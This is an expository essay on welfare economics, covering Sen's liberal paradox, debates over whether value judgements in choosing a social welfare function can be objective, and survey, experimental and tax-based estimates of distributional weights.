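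Sen (1970) posed a more famous challenge, which takes everybody's preferences as given. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* starts from the idea that people should decide some matters for themselves, such as the colour of their walls or whether they sleep on their backs, whatever the majority wants. Its example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two people whom we can call Prude and Lewd.

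| | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would dislike reading the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude had to.

If Prude may decide whether he reads the book, society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". If Lewd has the same right, society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle society must rank them that way too. The social ranking is then circular, and every outcome is worse than some other. Sen proved more generally that no rule that works for every profile of preferences can satisfy the Pareto principle and also let at least two people each decide between one pair of outcomes.

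A liberal could avoid the circle by ranking "Lewd reads it" first, "nobody reads it" second and "Prude reads it" last. This ranking is consistent, but it overrides a preference that both people share. Bergson's E can therefore represent this ranking, but not a function W that rises with both people's utilities.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and others have defended the Pareto principle by arguing that people may trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and they would reach the outcome both prefer without coercion or any violation of rights. But this doesn't settle how to rank the outcomes if they make no such deal, and enforcing the deal would require somebody to check that Prude read the book.

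Julian Blau showed that the conflict arises only if people have "nosy" preferences about each other's affairs. We could avoid it by refusing to count preferences such as Lewd's wish that Prude should read the book. This may well be the best solution, but it means deciding which preferences deserve respect. Arrow had called that decision a value judgement and declined to make it in advance.

Everyone in this dispute can agree about what Prude and Lewd want and still disagree about which outcome is best. So the Pareto principle is a value judgement, although a widely shared one. One can also reject it for reasons unrelated to rights. Atkinson cites Plato's proposal that the richest citizens should have at most four times as much as the poorest. Someone who accepts that limit might object to a gain for the rich that leaves nobody else worse off, because they fear the wider gap will harm society.

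### Examining the criteria

Even if economists cannot avoid value judgements, they can examine them, and Atkinson complained that they had stopped doing so. None of the 46 regular articles in the 2006 volume of the *Economic Journal* dealt with welfare criteria, but he found that five of the first fifteen referred to "optimal" grants, "inefficient" equilibria, the welfare effects of a rule or the like. He thought that economists usually justify such statements by assuming that everyone has the same interests or that everyone accepts the sum of utilities as the welfare criterion, or by looking for changes that harm nobody.

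He showed how much the criterion can matter by measuring growth in the United States in two ways. Average household income rose by a fifth between 1990 and 2006, but the geometric mean, which gives equal importance to equal percentage gains, barely rose. The two can diverge because the geometric mean depends on who gains. If two people have incomes of 100 and 25, their average is 62.5 and their geometric mean is the square root of 100 × 25, or 50. Another 50 units raises the average to 87.5 whoever gets it, but raises the geometric mean to about 61 if the richer person gets it and about 87 if the poorer one does. Both measures are arithmetically correct, but an economist who reports only the average has chosen to ignore who gained.

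Atkinson also asked why the European Union wanted to raise the employment rate. If a 63-year-old gives up her job to look after her grandchildren, the rate falls, although she may be doing useful work that she prefers. He accepted that the target might be justified because paid work helps people take part in society. But that reason applies more clearly to young people than to those over 55, and it makes the quality of jobs matter as well as their number, so examining the criterion would change the policy.

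Robbins might have called this moral philosophy rather than economics. The label hardly matters, as long as someone who understands the policy does the work. Atkinson's examples required knowledge of both economics and moral philosophy, since a philosopher might not have noticed how the employment rate accounts for grandparents.

### How much of the separation survives

Even factual analysis can raise questions of value when the evidence is uncertain. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates values from science much as Weber and Samuelson did. Values determine what counts as social welfare, and science provides knowledge of each policy's consequences. But he adds that the available data often fit several theories, and economists tend to pick one and present its predictions as if they were certain. Someone who acts on the chosen theory bears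 what philosophers call inductive risk, the chance of accepting a hypothesis that turns out to be wrong.

The earlier calculation of the tax on Ann's earnings assumed that if the share she keeps of each unit falls by 1 per cent, she earns 1 per cent less. The best rate under maximin was then 50 per cent. Suppose the evidence shows only that her earnings fall by somewhere between 0.5 and 2 per cent. The best rate is 67 per cent for the weakest response and 33 per cent for the strongest. If the government chooses 67 per cent and the response is the strongest, Ben gets 50 per cent less than he could have had. If it chooses 33 per cent and the response is the weakest, he gets 29 per cent less. An economist who reports a single estimate therefore influences which mistake the government risks, perhaps without noticing.

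Manski's remedy is to report the whole range that the evidence supports and to state separately the rule for choosing under uncertainty. This keeps more of Weber's distinction than many philosophers of science now think possible. Manski quotes Holman and Wilholt, two such philosophers, who wrote in 2022 that the debate over whether values have a legitimate role in science had "largely come to a close", with growing acceptance that they do. Hammersley (2017), writing about sociology, argues that Weber's position is mostly sound and that people rejected it largely because they misunderstood it.

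Hammersley's defence is convincing for part of the position. Mongin imagines a Muslim economist who reports that religious disapproval of pork affects how much of it people eat in East London, and adds that he too disapproves of eating it. He has made a value judgement, but his estimate would be the same without it. By contrast, the location of the park changes when the analyst replaces willingness to pay with utility. Asking whether a result would change if the values changed is therefore more useful than asking whether the economist has any values.

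Statements of the form "given this function, this allocation is best" pass that test, but they need more conditions than Samuelson's version suggests. A tax rate of 50 per cent is best for Ann and Ben if we rank outcomes by the lower utility, if she gets twice as much utility as he does from the same income, if those utilities correctly measure how well off they are, and if her earnings respond as assumed. An economist can assert all of this without believing that maximin is right. But he cannot promise that the list of conditions is complete, because he and his colleagues are least likely to notice a judgement they all share.

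## Can the choice among efficient outcomes be objective?

Stating the value judgement behind a recommendation lets others inspect it, but doesn't show that it is better than a rival judgement. According to Mongin, many economists assume that people can argue rationally about mathematics and facts but not about values. If they are right, choosing 50–50 over 80–20 for Ann and Ben can only reflect the preferences of whoever chooses.

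Economists have given four arguments that the choice cannot be objective, often without distinguishing them: that no observation can verify the judgement, that value statements only express attitudes, that informed people go on disagreeing, and that there is no "society" whose viewpoint could be the right one. A good reply to one may not answer another. For example, one could reply to the first that a claim can be true even if it is impossible to verify, but this may not answer the other three.

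### The Brahmin's tenfold happiness

In his 1938 comment on how he came to his views, Robbins recalled a story he thought he had read in the works of the legal historian Henry Maine. An official in India was explaining Bentham's utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin, who objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he concluded that he couldn't settle their disagreement by the methods economists use for other questions about society.

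Some utilitarians also believed that people differ in their capacity for happiness. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reports that Francis Edgeworth, a pioneer of mathematical economics, held this view and so did not conclude that equal incomes would maximise total happiness. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another. If every feeling were stronger in the same ratio, nobody could discover the difference, because the person would still make the same choices.

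But this argument relies on a standard of evidence that hardly anyone accepts elsewhere. Pearce points out that if a statement has meaning only when observation can test it, it is meaningless even to ask whether another person has feelings or merely behaves as if he did. Independent Indian's *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) similarly describes Robbins's doubts as "a species of solipsism", the view that one can know only one's own mind.

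Pearce imagines choosing between two alternatives for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so he leans towards x. He then learns that the four would have 1,001 toys to choose from under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that doctors would treat only under y. The children's rankings have not changed, but Pearce now prefers y. Most people would do the same, without needing proof that the sick child has more at stake.

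Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, explains that this is reasonable because we need justified beliefs about other people's welfare, not infallible ones. Suppose ten students each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string, out of our sight. Seven report that their red piece is longer, and three report that their blue piece is longer. We would be justified in believing that the red pieces are longer in total, even though one student might have cut a very long blue piece. Without evidence of that, we have no reason to give any student's report extra weight.

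Coakley relies here on Harsanyi's principle that if two people behave alike in every relevant way we can observe, it is bad scientific method to assume a hidden difference between them. So if the Brahmin and the untouchable respond in the same way to hunger, illness and the death of a child, we have no reason to believe in the tenfold difference. We can't rule it out, but the same is true of many claims that scientists reasonably reject.

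Murray Rothbard, an American economist of the Austrian school, raised a more radical objection in the Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*. He argued that "equal capacity for satisfaction" is meaningless because satisfaction has no unit. But he accepted that a person can rank her own satisfactions without a unit, so the lack of one can't by itself make a comparison meaningless.

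These replies make comparisons of happiness defensible, but they don't answer Robbins's other argument, that we can't determine by measurement how much each person's happiness should count. Coakley's principle of giving everyone's evidence equal weight doesn't answer it either. He defends the principle as sound method and, separately, as a matter of equal moral concern, but the moral defence is itself a value judgement.

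### Putnam on facts and values

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam challenged the assumption that questions observation can't settle are beyond reason. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), which criticises Robbins by name, he argued that scientists constantly rely on values. When several theories fit the same observations, scientists choose among them by judging which is simpler, more coherent or more plausible. No experiment shows that we ought to prefer a simpler theory, so if unverifiable values were beyond reason, science would be too. Scarantino finds a similar reply to Robbins from 1933, in which the economist Ralph Souter remarked that even pure mathematics rests on initial conventions.

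Putnam also drew on thick words such as "cruel". He doubted that anyone could apply them correctly to new cases without understanding the evaluation behind them. He allowed that distinguishing facts from values can be useful, but he denied that every statement belongs wholly to one class or the other, and that only statements of fact can be reasonable or unreasonable.

His argument is convincing against anyone who dismisses ethics merely because it fails a test of observation. It does less to help someone choose a social welfare function. Scientists who prefer simple theories can point to a long record of successful predictions, but no comparable record supports setting α at 1 rather than 2.

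### Attitudes, truth and consistency

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer held that value statements are neither true nor false. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he argued that telling someone he acted wrongly in stealing money states only that he stole it. The word "wrongly" adds disapproval, as a tone of horror would. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson later developed this view, known as emotivism. He thought people also use value words to influence others, so that "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". Two people could therefore agree about all the facts and still have opposed attitudes.

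Mongin reports that emotivism inspired Little's 1950 reconstruction of welfare economics. Little stressed that words such as "welfare" are persuasive, so an economist who says that a change increases social welfare is recommending the change as well as describing it. This helped him find the value judgement in the compensation test. But a statement can both recommend something and be true, as when a doctor correctly says that an operation is necessary.

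The most influential reply to emotivism came from the British philosopher Peter Geach in the 1960s. A person can accept the statement "If it is wrong to leave Ben with nothing, it is wrong to pay Ann to do so" without having decided whether leaving Ben with nothing is wrong, so the first "wrong" can't be expressing her disapproval. But if she later decides that leaving Ben with nothing is wrong, and concludes that it is wrong to pay Ann to do so, her reasoning is valid only if "wrong" had the same meaning all along.

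Later philosophers, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, have tried to meet this objection with more elaborate theories, in which attitudes can contradict one another and we may call value judgements true. Philosophers still disagree about whether these theories succeed. The important point for welfare economics is that, even if emotivism is broadly correct, attitudes can be criticised for resting on false beliefs or for conflicting with one another. The utilitarian who inconsistently recommends 50–50 for Ann and Ben has made a mistake on any of these theories.

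### Judgements that evidence can overturn

Robbins thought science could often help settle disagreements about means, but that disagreement about ends was "thy blood or mine" unless both sides agreed to live and let live. Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that it is harder than this suggests to tell when a disagreement is about ends. He called a value judgement basic for a person if she would hold it in every conceivable circumstance, and non-basic if some facts would lead her to give it up.

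Suppose someone says that a country is better off when its national income rises. If she would withdraw that claim on learning that the poor had become poorer, Sen would call her judgement non-basic, and evidence about the incomes of the poor is relevant to it.

Or suppose a minister says that the tax rate on Ann's earnings should not exceed 50 per cent, because a higher rate would leave less money for Ben. His reason holds if Ann responds to the tax as the original example assumed. If her response is at the weak end of the range considered in the last section, a rate of 67 per cent would bring in more for Ben, and the minister has a reason to change his mind. If he still opposes the higher rate, he must have another reason, perhaps the belief that people are entitled to keep half of what they earn. We can then ask whether he would apply that belief to someone who got her job through bribery.

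Sen noted that we can show a value judgement to be non-basic by finding one case in which its holder abandons it, but we can never show it to be basic, because nobody can consider every possible case. So although argument may be unable to settle some disagreements about values, two people who disagree can't be sure that theirs is one of them. Mongin credits Sen with replacing the claim that values are closed to rational discussion with the weaker claim that value judgements differ markedly from judgements of fact and mathematics, in both logic and rhetoric.

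### Testing principles by their implications

We can also test a principle by comparing what it implies in an imagined case with what we think about the case on reflection. If the two conflict, we have to give up one or the other. Neutrality failed a test of this kind in Samuelson's chocolates example.

An example from Rothbard tests the idea that only utilities matter. He compares two changes that each benefit 99 per cent of people and harm 1 per cent. In one, the majority enslaves the minority, and in the other, the government stops paying the minority a subsidy. To make the example exact, suppose there are 100 people, each person starts with the same utility in both cases, and each change gives 99 people one more unit of utility and takes 50 from the remaining person.

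The sum of utilities rises by 49 in both cases. Maximin, the product and every other function of the form W(U1, ..., Un) must also treat the two changes alike, because the utilities are the same in both cases. Someone who thinks enslavement is worse must therefore either argue that the slave loses more utility than was assumed, or reject W and use a Bergson function E that takes account of slavery itself.

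A test like this can't prove a principle false on its own, because people may keep the principle and give up their judgement about the case. A utilitarian who feels uneasy about giving Ann 80 units and Ben 20 might explain the feeling as a habit formed in a world where people usually have similar needs. Rawls called the result of adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other "reflective equilibrium". Two careful people may reach different equilibria, but both will have discarded many principles, including some that looked attractive at first.

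### Persistent disagreement

Harsanyi and Rawls knew each other's arguments and had access to the same economics, but they never agreed about maximin. If there were a correct answer, it seems that able and informed people should converge on it. Scarantino notes that Robbins had argued similarly that comparisons of satisfaction are conventions. The philosopher John Mackie gave the argument its best-known general form in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that differences between moral codes are easier to explain by people's different ways of life than by supposing that some people perceive objective values more clearly than others.

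Some of the disagreement has other explanations. People who want different tax rates may disagree about how much Ann would cut her work, or each may favour the rate that benefits them. Harsanyi and Rawls were also partly answering different questions, since only Rawls confined his principle to basic institutions. But two people who agreed about Ann's response, were answering the same question and had no personal stake in the tax rate could still disagree about how much priority Ben should get.

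The stronger reply is that the argument undermines itself. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether persistent disagreement shows that there is no truth to find. If it did, there would be no truth about whether it does. Disagreement is better evidence that a question is hard than that it has no answer. An adviser who learns that equally thoughtful colleagues reject her value of α should become less confident in it, but she need not conclude that no value is better than any other. She and her colleagues may also agree on much else, such as that 50–50 is better than 1–1.

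### The case for moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose a hospital has one dose of an antibiotic. It can give the dose to a child who will otherwise die, or to a healthy man who is curious about the taste. A realist says that giving it to the man would be worse, and would still be worse if everybody came to approve of it. She thinks we are more certain of this than of any philosophical theory that implies otherwise, so we should reject any such theory.

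The philosopher David Enoch bases an argument for moral realism on how we settle conflicts. If Ann wants to go to the cinema and Ben wants to go to a concert, it is fair to weigh their preferences equally and perhaps toss a coin. But if Ann wants to take Cara's food and Ben thinks that would be wrong, Ben has no obligation to toss a coin. This difference would be hard to explain if Ben's moral view were only another preference. Opponents of realism can answer that our attitudes about which preferences deserve equal treatment explain the difference without any independent moral truth.

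Realists also have to explain how anybody could know such truths. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped our basic evaluative attitudes by favouring those that helped our ancestors to reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if these attitudes also matched independent moral truths. Realists reply that evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which has let us discover mathematical truths that were of no use to our ancestors. But mathematicians have proofs to check, so the comparison helps less with ethics.

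Even if realism is right, it may not determine which W to use. The antibiotic case is easy, and nearly every function discussed so far gives the right answer. A realist could hold that there is a true answer in that case but none about whether 50–50 is better than 61–39. People who believe in objective ethics also disagree about its content. Rothbard thought a rational ethics might be possible, as Plato and Aristotle had believed. In his later work he defended one based on natural rights, under which any tax on Ann's earnings is theft. Parfit also came to believe in objective moral truths, but he took the priority view seriously.

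Rothbard nevertheless agreed with Robbins that economics can't supply ethical conclusions. He compared economics to medicine, which can show that a drug cures a disease but not whether anyone should cure it. An ethical science, if one were possible, would have to draw on the findings of all the other sciences. So someone can accept Robbins's limit on economics without concluding that ethics is a matter of taste. Robbins's arguments show that economists have to look outside economics for a value of α, but not whether they would find good reasons for one there.

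### Buchanan's objection to social welfare

James Buchanan objected to the idea of social welfare itself. In a 1954 article excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he wrote that voting and markets both rest on a philosophy of individualism, which "presumes no social utility". In a later passage, also quoted by Cafe Hayek, he argued that individuals' values are the only ones that matter because they are the only ones that exist. On this view, asking what society prefers makes no sense, so Buchanan rejected Arrow's demand for a consistent social ranking.

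Buchanan even saw an advantage in majority cycles like the one among Ann, Ben and Cara. Each of them has a chance to be on the winning side next time, and no majority can dominate permanently.

Buchanan wanted economists to study the rules under which people reach agreements. Econlib's *Marginal Notes on Reading Political Philosophy*, an appendix to his 1962 book with Gordon Tullock, *The Calculus of Consent*, describes the state as a set of rules through which individuals act collectively. According to Liberty Fund, Buchanan saw efficiency as emerging when people make exchanges under suitable rules, whereas in Samuelson's theory a government could in principle impose it.

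The earlier reform shows how agreement can replace W. It would move Ann from 50 units to 90 and Ben from 50 to 20. If both must consent, Ben will refuse unless Ann pays him at least 30 units. She will pay up to 40, since that leaves her with the 50 she started with. Any payment between 30 and 40 makes the reform acceptable to both, and no outsider has to rank the results.

But bargaining takes time, and one person can hold out for a better deal. Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of the same book, therefore weighs the gains from collective decisions against the time and effort needed to reach them. The gains are greatest under unanimity, but the best rule is the one at which the gain from requiring slightly more agreement would equal the value of the extra time and effort. People could unanimously adopt a constitution that lets them decide everyday matters by a smaller majority.

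Requiring consent protects whatever distribution people start with, even a very unequal one. If Ann has 90 units and Ben has 10, she can veto every transfer to him. Buchanan and Tullock answered that people choose constitutional rules without knowing how those rules will affect them, so they have a reason to choose fair ones. But people know a good deal about their prospects, and Ann would know that she was rich. Econlib's *The Problem of Social Choice in a 700 Words* says that for Buchanan an implicit social contract would be the only true social choice. We have to work out what people would agree to in such a contract, and Harsanyi and Rawls reached different answers from similar starting points.

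The best reply to Buchanan's objection is that a Bergson function doesn't have to express society's viewpoint. A teacher can say that this year's class is taller on average than last year's without believing that a class is a person. Similarly, a person who says that 50–50 is better than 45–45 is making a judgement about Ann and Ben. Coakley suggests that the overall good may be what we get by combining everything we know about the good of individuals in an unbiased and coherent way, which doesn't require a social mind.

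The objection does succeed against anyone who claims to have discovered what society itself wants. Rothbard made this criticism of the economist Jerome Rothenberg, who identified the welfare function with society's existing process for making decisions. Samuelson was less exposed to it. *Samuelson's social welfare function and Buchanan's critique* argues that both he and Buchanan left normative judgements to the people they studied, who were members of families in Samuelson's work and of small clubs in Buchanan's. It is less clear that Samuelson avoided making such judgements himself at the scale of a nation, because a government can't assume that citizens share aims as members of a family might. Despite such criticism, economists still use social welfare functions to study climate change, optimal taxes and growth, as Econlib's *Seeking an Explanation for the Stagnation* notes.

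### What many functions agree on

People who can't agree on a welfare function may still agree on how to rank particular outcomes. For example, transferring 10 units of income from the person with 60 to the person with 10 changes the distribution (10,60,80) into (20,50,80). The donor still has more than the recipient, so this is an improvement according to the Pigou-Dalton principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the main kind of ethical axiom in the measurement of inequality. Anyone who accepts the principle must prefer (20,50,80), whether they use maximin, the product of incomes or something else.

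A simple way to find such cases without looking for the transfer is to list the incomes from lowest to highest and add them up one at a time.

| Distribution | Poorest person | Two poorest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20,50,80) | 20 | 70 | 150 |
| (10,60,80) | 10 | 70 | 150 |
| (25,40,100) | 25 | 65 | 165 |

The totals for (20,50,80) are never below those for (10,60,80), and one is higher. Whenever this happens, we can turn the worse distribution into the better one by swapping people's positions, giving somebody extra income, or making transfers from richer to poorer. Every function that increases with the extra income and the transfers, and doesn't change with the swaps, must therefore rank the better distribution higher. Atkinson published a version of this result for equal totals in 1970, and Anthony Shorrocks extended it to unequal totals in 1983.

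The more familiar Lorenz curve uses percentages instead of amounts. In the United States in 2006, for example, the poorest fifth received 3.7 per cent of all income and the poorest two fifths received 13.1 per cent. Percentages show how equally people share income but not how much there is, so they can't show whether a more equal distribution also has less total income.

The test can't rank (20,50,80) against (25,40,100). The poorest person and the group as a whole have more in the second, but the two poorest together have more in the first. The product of incomes is 80,000 for the first and 100,000 for the second, so the product rule ranks the second higher. Every other member of the α family does too, if we apply the formula to incomes.

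But suppose that people need 50 units to live decently, and that a function counts each unit up to 50 in full and each further unit as a tenth. The first distribution then scores 20 + 50 + 53 = 123, and the second scores 25 + 40 + 55 = 120. This function also rises with each person's income and never falls when income is transferred from richer to poorer, but it ranks the first distribution higher because one more person has enough.

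The result depends on several assumptions. Both distributions must contain the same number of people. Incomes must be comparable, so that 20 units mean the same whoever receives them, and nothing else about the people or how they got their incomes can matter. The function must be impartial, so that its value stays the same if two people swap incomes. Its value must rise when one person's income rises and nobody's falls, and when income is transferred from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their order.

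Someone who believes people should get what they deserve could reject impartiality, and Rothbard would reject the transfers if the government made them by force. Ann and Ben don't satisfy the assumption about comparable incomes, because Ann gets twice as much utility as Ben from any given amount. If we ignored this and applied the test to their incomes, 50–50 would rank above every other division of the 100 units.

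If we accept the common scale, we can instead apply the test to their utilities. At 45–45, the lower utility is 6.7 and the total is 20.1, compared with 0 and 20 at 100–0. The wasteful 45–45 division is therefore better according to every function that is impartial, increases with utility and is averse to inequality in utility.

The test also rules out many efficient divisions. If Ann gets more than 80 units, both the total and Ben's utility are lower than at 80–20. If she gets fewer than 20, her utility is the lower one, and both it and the total are less than at 20–80. Every function of this kind therefore reaches its maximum between 80–20 and 20–80, a range that contains 61 of the 101 efficient whole-unit divisions. Within this range, any change that raises the lower utility also reduces the total, so the test can't narrow the choice further.

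### Which kinds of objectivity survive

No choice of W is objective in the sense that observation or economic theory alone can establish it. Robbins was right about this, although he was too pessimistic about comparing people's satisfactions. No one can claim that all informed people accept a particular function, or that it expresses the will of society as a single agent.

But we also call a judge objective when she treats the parties alike, and a scientist objective when he changes his mind in response to evidence and argument. None of the four objections shows that choices about distribution can't be objective in these ways. The Brahmin isn't objective in either way if he claims a special capacity without evidence and wouldn't accept the same claim from somebody else.

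It remains unsettled whether some distributive claims are also true independently of everyone's attitudes. Realists have a good case about the antibiotic, but nobody has an equally good one for ranking 50–50 above 61–39. An adviser who ranks 45–45 above 100–0 can give a minister reasons that anyone who accepts impartiality and a modest aversion to inequality would have to take seriously. She can also give reasons for recommending 50–50 over 61–39, but a colleague could accept the same facts and standards of argument and still reasonably disagree.

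## What surveys and government practice show about distributional weights

A finance ministry that wants to weigh gains to the rich against gains to the poor needs numerical weights, but a range of weights is morally defensible. It could try to narrow the range by finding out which weights people already accept. Researchers have asked members of the public for their weights, watched them divide money between strangers, and inferred weights from tax systems. The British and American governments have also published weights for their analysts to use.

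### Asking for the weights

*What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of a representative sample of 2,068 adults in the United Kingdom. Respondents first rated their satisfaction with their own lives from 0 to 10. They then rated how important it is to raise somebody's satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The researchers fixed the importance of a move from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents gave each higher step a number from 0 to 100.

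| Starting level | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance of one more point | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The α family fits these answers best when α is 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of everyone's satisfaction. If we treat life satisfaction as the utility in the example of Ann and Ben, Ann gets about 62 of the 100 units at this α.

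Such weights can reverse a decision. Suppose one policy raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another with the same cost raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second policy produces more points in total, but with the median weights the first scores higher, at 100,000 compared with 75,000.

Respondents differed a good deal. The mean estimate of α was 0.62, higher than the median because a minority was much more averse to inequality. Among people who rated their own lives at 10, α was 0.14, compared with 0.53 among those at 2 or below. It was 0.55 for adults under 35 and 0.36 for those aged 55 or over. α was higher in households with incomes above £60,000 (0.54) than in those below £20,000 (0.44), so self-interest doesn't explain all of these differences.

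α differed most between people who understood the task and people who didn't. For the 21 per cent who said the questions made no sense at all, α was −0.10, which would mean giving slightly more importance to people who are already satisfied. For those who said the questions made complete sense, it was 0.61. Many of the confused respondents gave every step the same number, so we may learn little about their ethics from their answers.

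The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Layard and Oparina compare their findings with a 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If a move from 2 to 4 is worth 100, the gambles imply that a move from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13, while the direct survey implies a value above 50. In the α family, the gambles correspond to an α of roughly 1.8 to 3.3, which would give Ann between 32 and 40 units instead of 62, and Ben the larger share.

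Studies of income inequality show a similar pattern. When researchers ask people whether to take money from a richer person and give part of it to a poorer one, estimates of α usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5. When they ask people to choose between whole societies, estimates run from 1 to over 3.

Neither method is clearly the right one. A gamble may measure caution about risk, which can differ from a person's view about inequality between people. But a respondent who rates the importance of a step gives up nothing. Someone who enters 50 for a move from 8 to 9 may not realise her answer implies that helping 2,000 satisfied people is as good as helping 1,000 miserable ones. She may also think that the step from 2 to 3 is a bigger improvement than the step from 8 to 9. Her answer would then reflect the size of the benefit rather than priority for the worse-off, but the estimate of α assumes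 that all the steps are equal.

### Dividing strangers' earnings

Another approach is to let people decide how much real money other people receive. In a typical spectator experiment, two workers do a job and one of them receives all the pay. A spectator who gains nothing either way can leave the payments alone or move some of the money to the other worker. The researchers vary whether the inequality comes from a lottery or a difference in performance, and sometimes part of the money is lost when the spectator moves it.

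Three patterns of choice now have standard labels. Egalitarians equalise the payments whether the difference came from luck or better work, libertarians leave them alone in both cases, and meritocrats equalise when the cause was luck but let the better worker keep more.

The largest of these studies, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), had more than 65,000 participants in 60 countries. The source of the inequality affected people's choices much more than the cost of redistributing. Meritocrats were most common in the West, and people in different countries disagreed mainly about whether inequality due to luck is fair. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study, majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck.

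Smaller experiments also find large differences. Urban's *Fair or Unfair?* (2025) describes one in which over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway considered two children who had done the same task, only one of whom had been rewarded. The Norwegians were far more inclined to equalise. Within countries, richer people tend to be more meritocratic than poorer ones, according to *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022). NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026) summarises an experiment with over 7,000 Americans, in which many spectators accepted extreme inequality between the winner of a contest and the runner-up.

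Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that high stakes made no significant difference to the fairness preferences they measured. They also found that most people take intermediate positions, so the three labels describe the ends of a range better than they describe most respondents.

These results complicate any attempt to estimate α. Suppose a spectator divides 10 units equally between two workers when one of them won the units in a lottery, but gives that worker 8 when the worker earned them. If the workers' utilities depend only on their money, no function W of those utilities can account for the difference, whatever the value of α. Bergson's E can, because the description of an outcome may include how people got what they have. A survey that asks about levels of satisfaction without mentioning their causes therefore omits something that matters to many people.

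### Inferring weights from taxes

Economists can also start with an existing tax and calculate the weights that would make it the best one, instead of choosing weights and calculating the best tax.

In the earlier example, the government taxes Ann's earnings and gives the money to Ben, and Ann works less as the rate rises. At a rate of 25 per cent, a slight increase costs Ann 1.5 units for every extra unit Ben receives. A government that valued Ben's extra unit at more than 1.5 of Ann's would raise the rate, and one that valued it at less would lower it. A government that considers 25 per cent exactly right must therefore value Ben's extra unit at 1.5 of Ann's. At 40 per cent, a slight increase costs Ann three units for each one Ben receives, so the implied weight on Ben's unit is three.

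The calculation depends on how Ann responds to the tax. The implied weight at 25 per cent is 1.2 if she responds weakly and 3 if she responds strongly, using the range of responses from the discussion of uncertain evidence. Two researchers who make different assumptions about her response can therefore attribute very different ethical views to the government that set the tax.

Implied weights can also reflect a government's mistakes. Suppose it sets the rate at 40 per cent, believing that Ann will respond weakly, which implies a weight of 1.5. If she responds strongly instead, any rate above 33 per cent reduces what Ben receives, so a tax cut would help them both. No positive weights could make 40 per cent the best rate. A researcher who knew Ann's true response would calculate a negative weight, as if the government wanted to harm one of them, when it had only misjudged how much she would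 work.

A recent British estimate comes from a related method, which assumes that the tax system takes an equal amount of utility from everybody. If an extra pound matters less to the rich, they have to pay more pounds to make the same sacrifice. The rate at which taxes rise with income then indicates how fast the value of a pound falls. Economists express this as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when income rises by 1 per cent:

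elasticity = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

For someone who pays 20 per cent of her income in tax and 30 per cent of her last pound, the elasticity is ln 0.7 / ln 0.8, or about 1.6. Under a flat tax it would be 1.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) cite an estimate of 1.515 from a contemporary UK tax schedule and one of about 1.57 for 1949 to 2010. The two figures are close, which suggests that British taxes have followed a fairly stable pattern. But the pattern need not be an ethical one because, as Freeman and Groom point out, tax schedules also reflect the need for revenue, worries about work incentives and tax avoidance, and political bargaining. They add that nobody can test the assumption of equal sacrifice separately from the assumed form of utility.

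Equal sacrifice is also a debatable principle. A utilitarian who could tax people without affecting their work would want the last pound taken from each person to hurt equally, which would require much heavier taxes on the rich. So even a perfect estimate would measure how fast marginal utility falls only if Parliament had followed a principle she rejects.

### Letting the weights depend on fairness

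In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed a way to bring views like those of the meritocratic spectators into tax theory. They dropped the requirement that the weights come from a single function of utilities. Instead, the analyst states directly how much an extra pound to each person is worth, which can depend on anything people consider relevant to fairness, such as how hard someone works or how much tax she already pays. In this approach, a tax system is best if no small reform would increase the weighted sum of gains and losses.

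Suppose Ann got her well-paid job through an uncle, and people therefore count an extra unit for Ben as three times as valuable as one for her. With her original response to taxes, the best rate is 40 per cent. If she had qualified by studying at night while working in a shop, people might count an extra unit for Ben as 1.5 times as valuable, and the best rate would be 25 per cent. Her income, her utility and her response to the tax could be the same in both cases.

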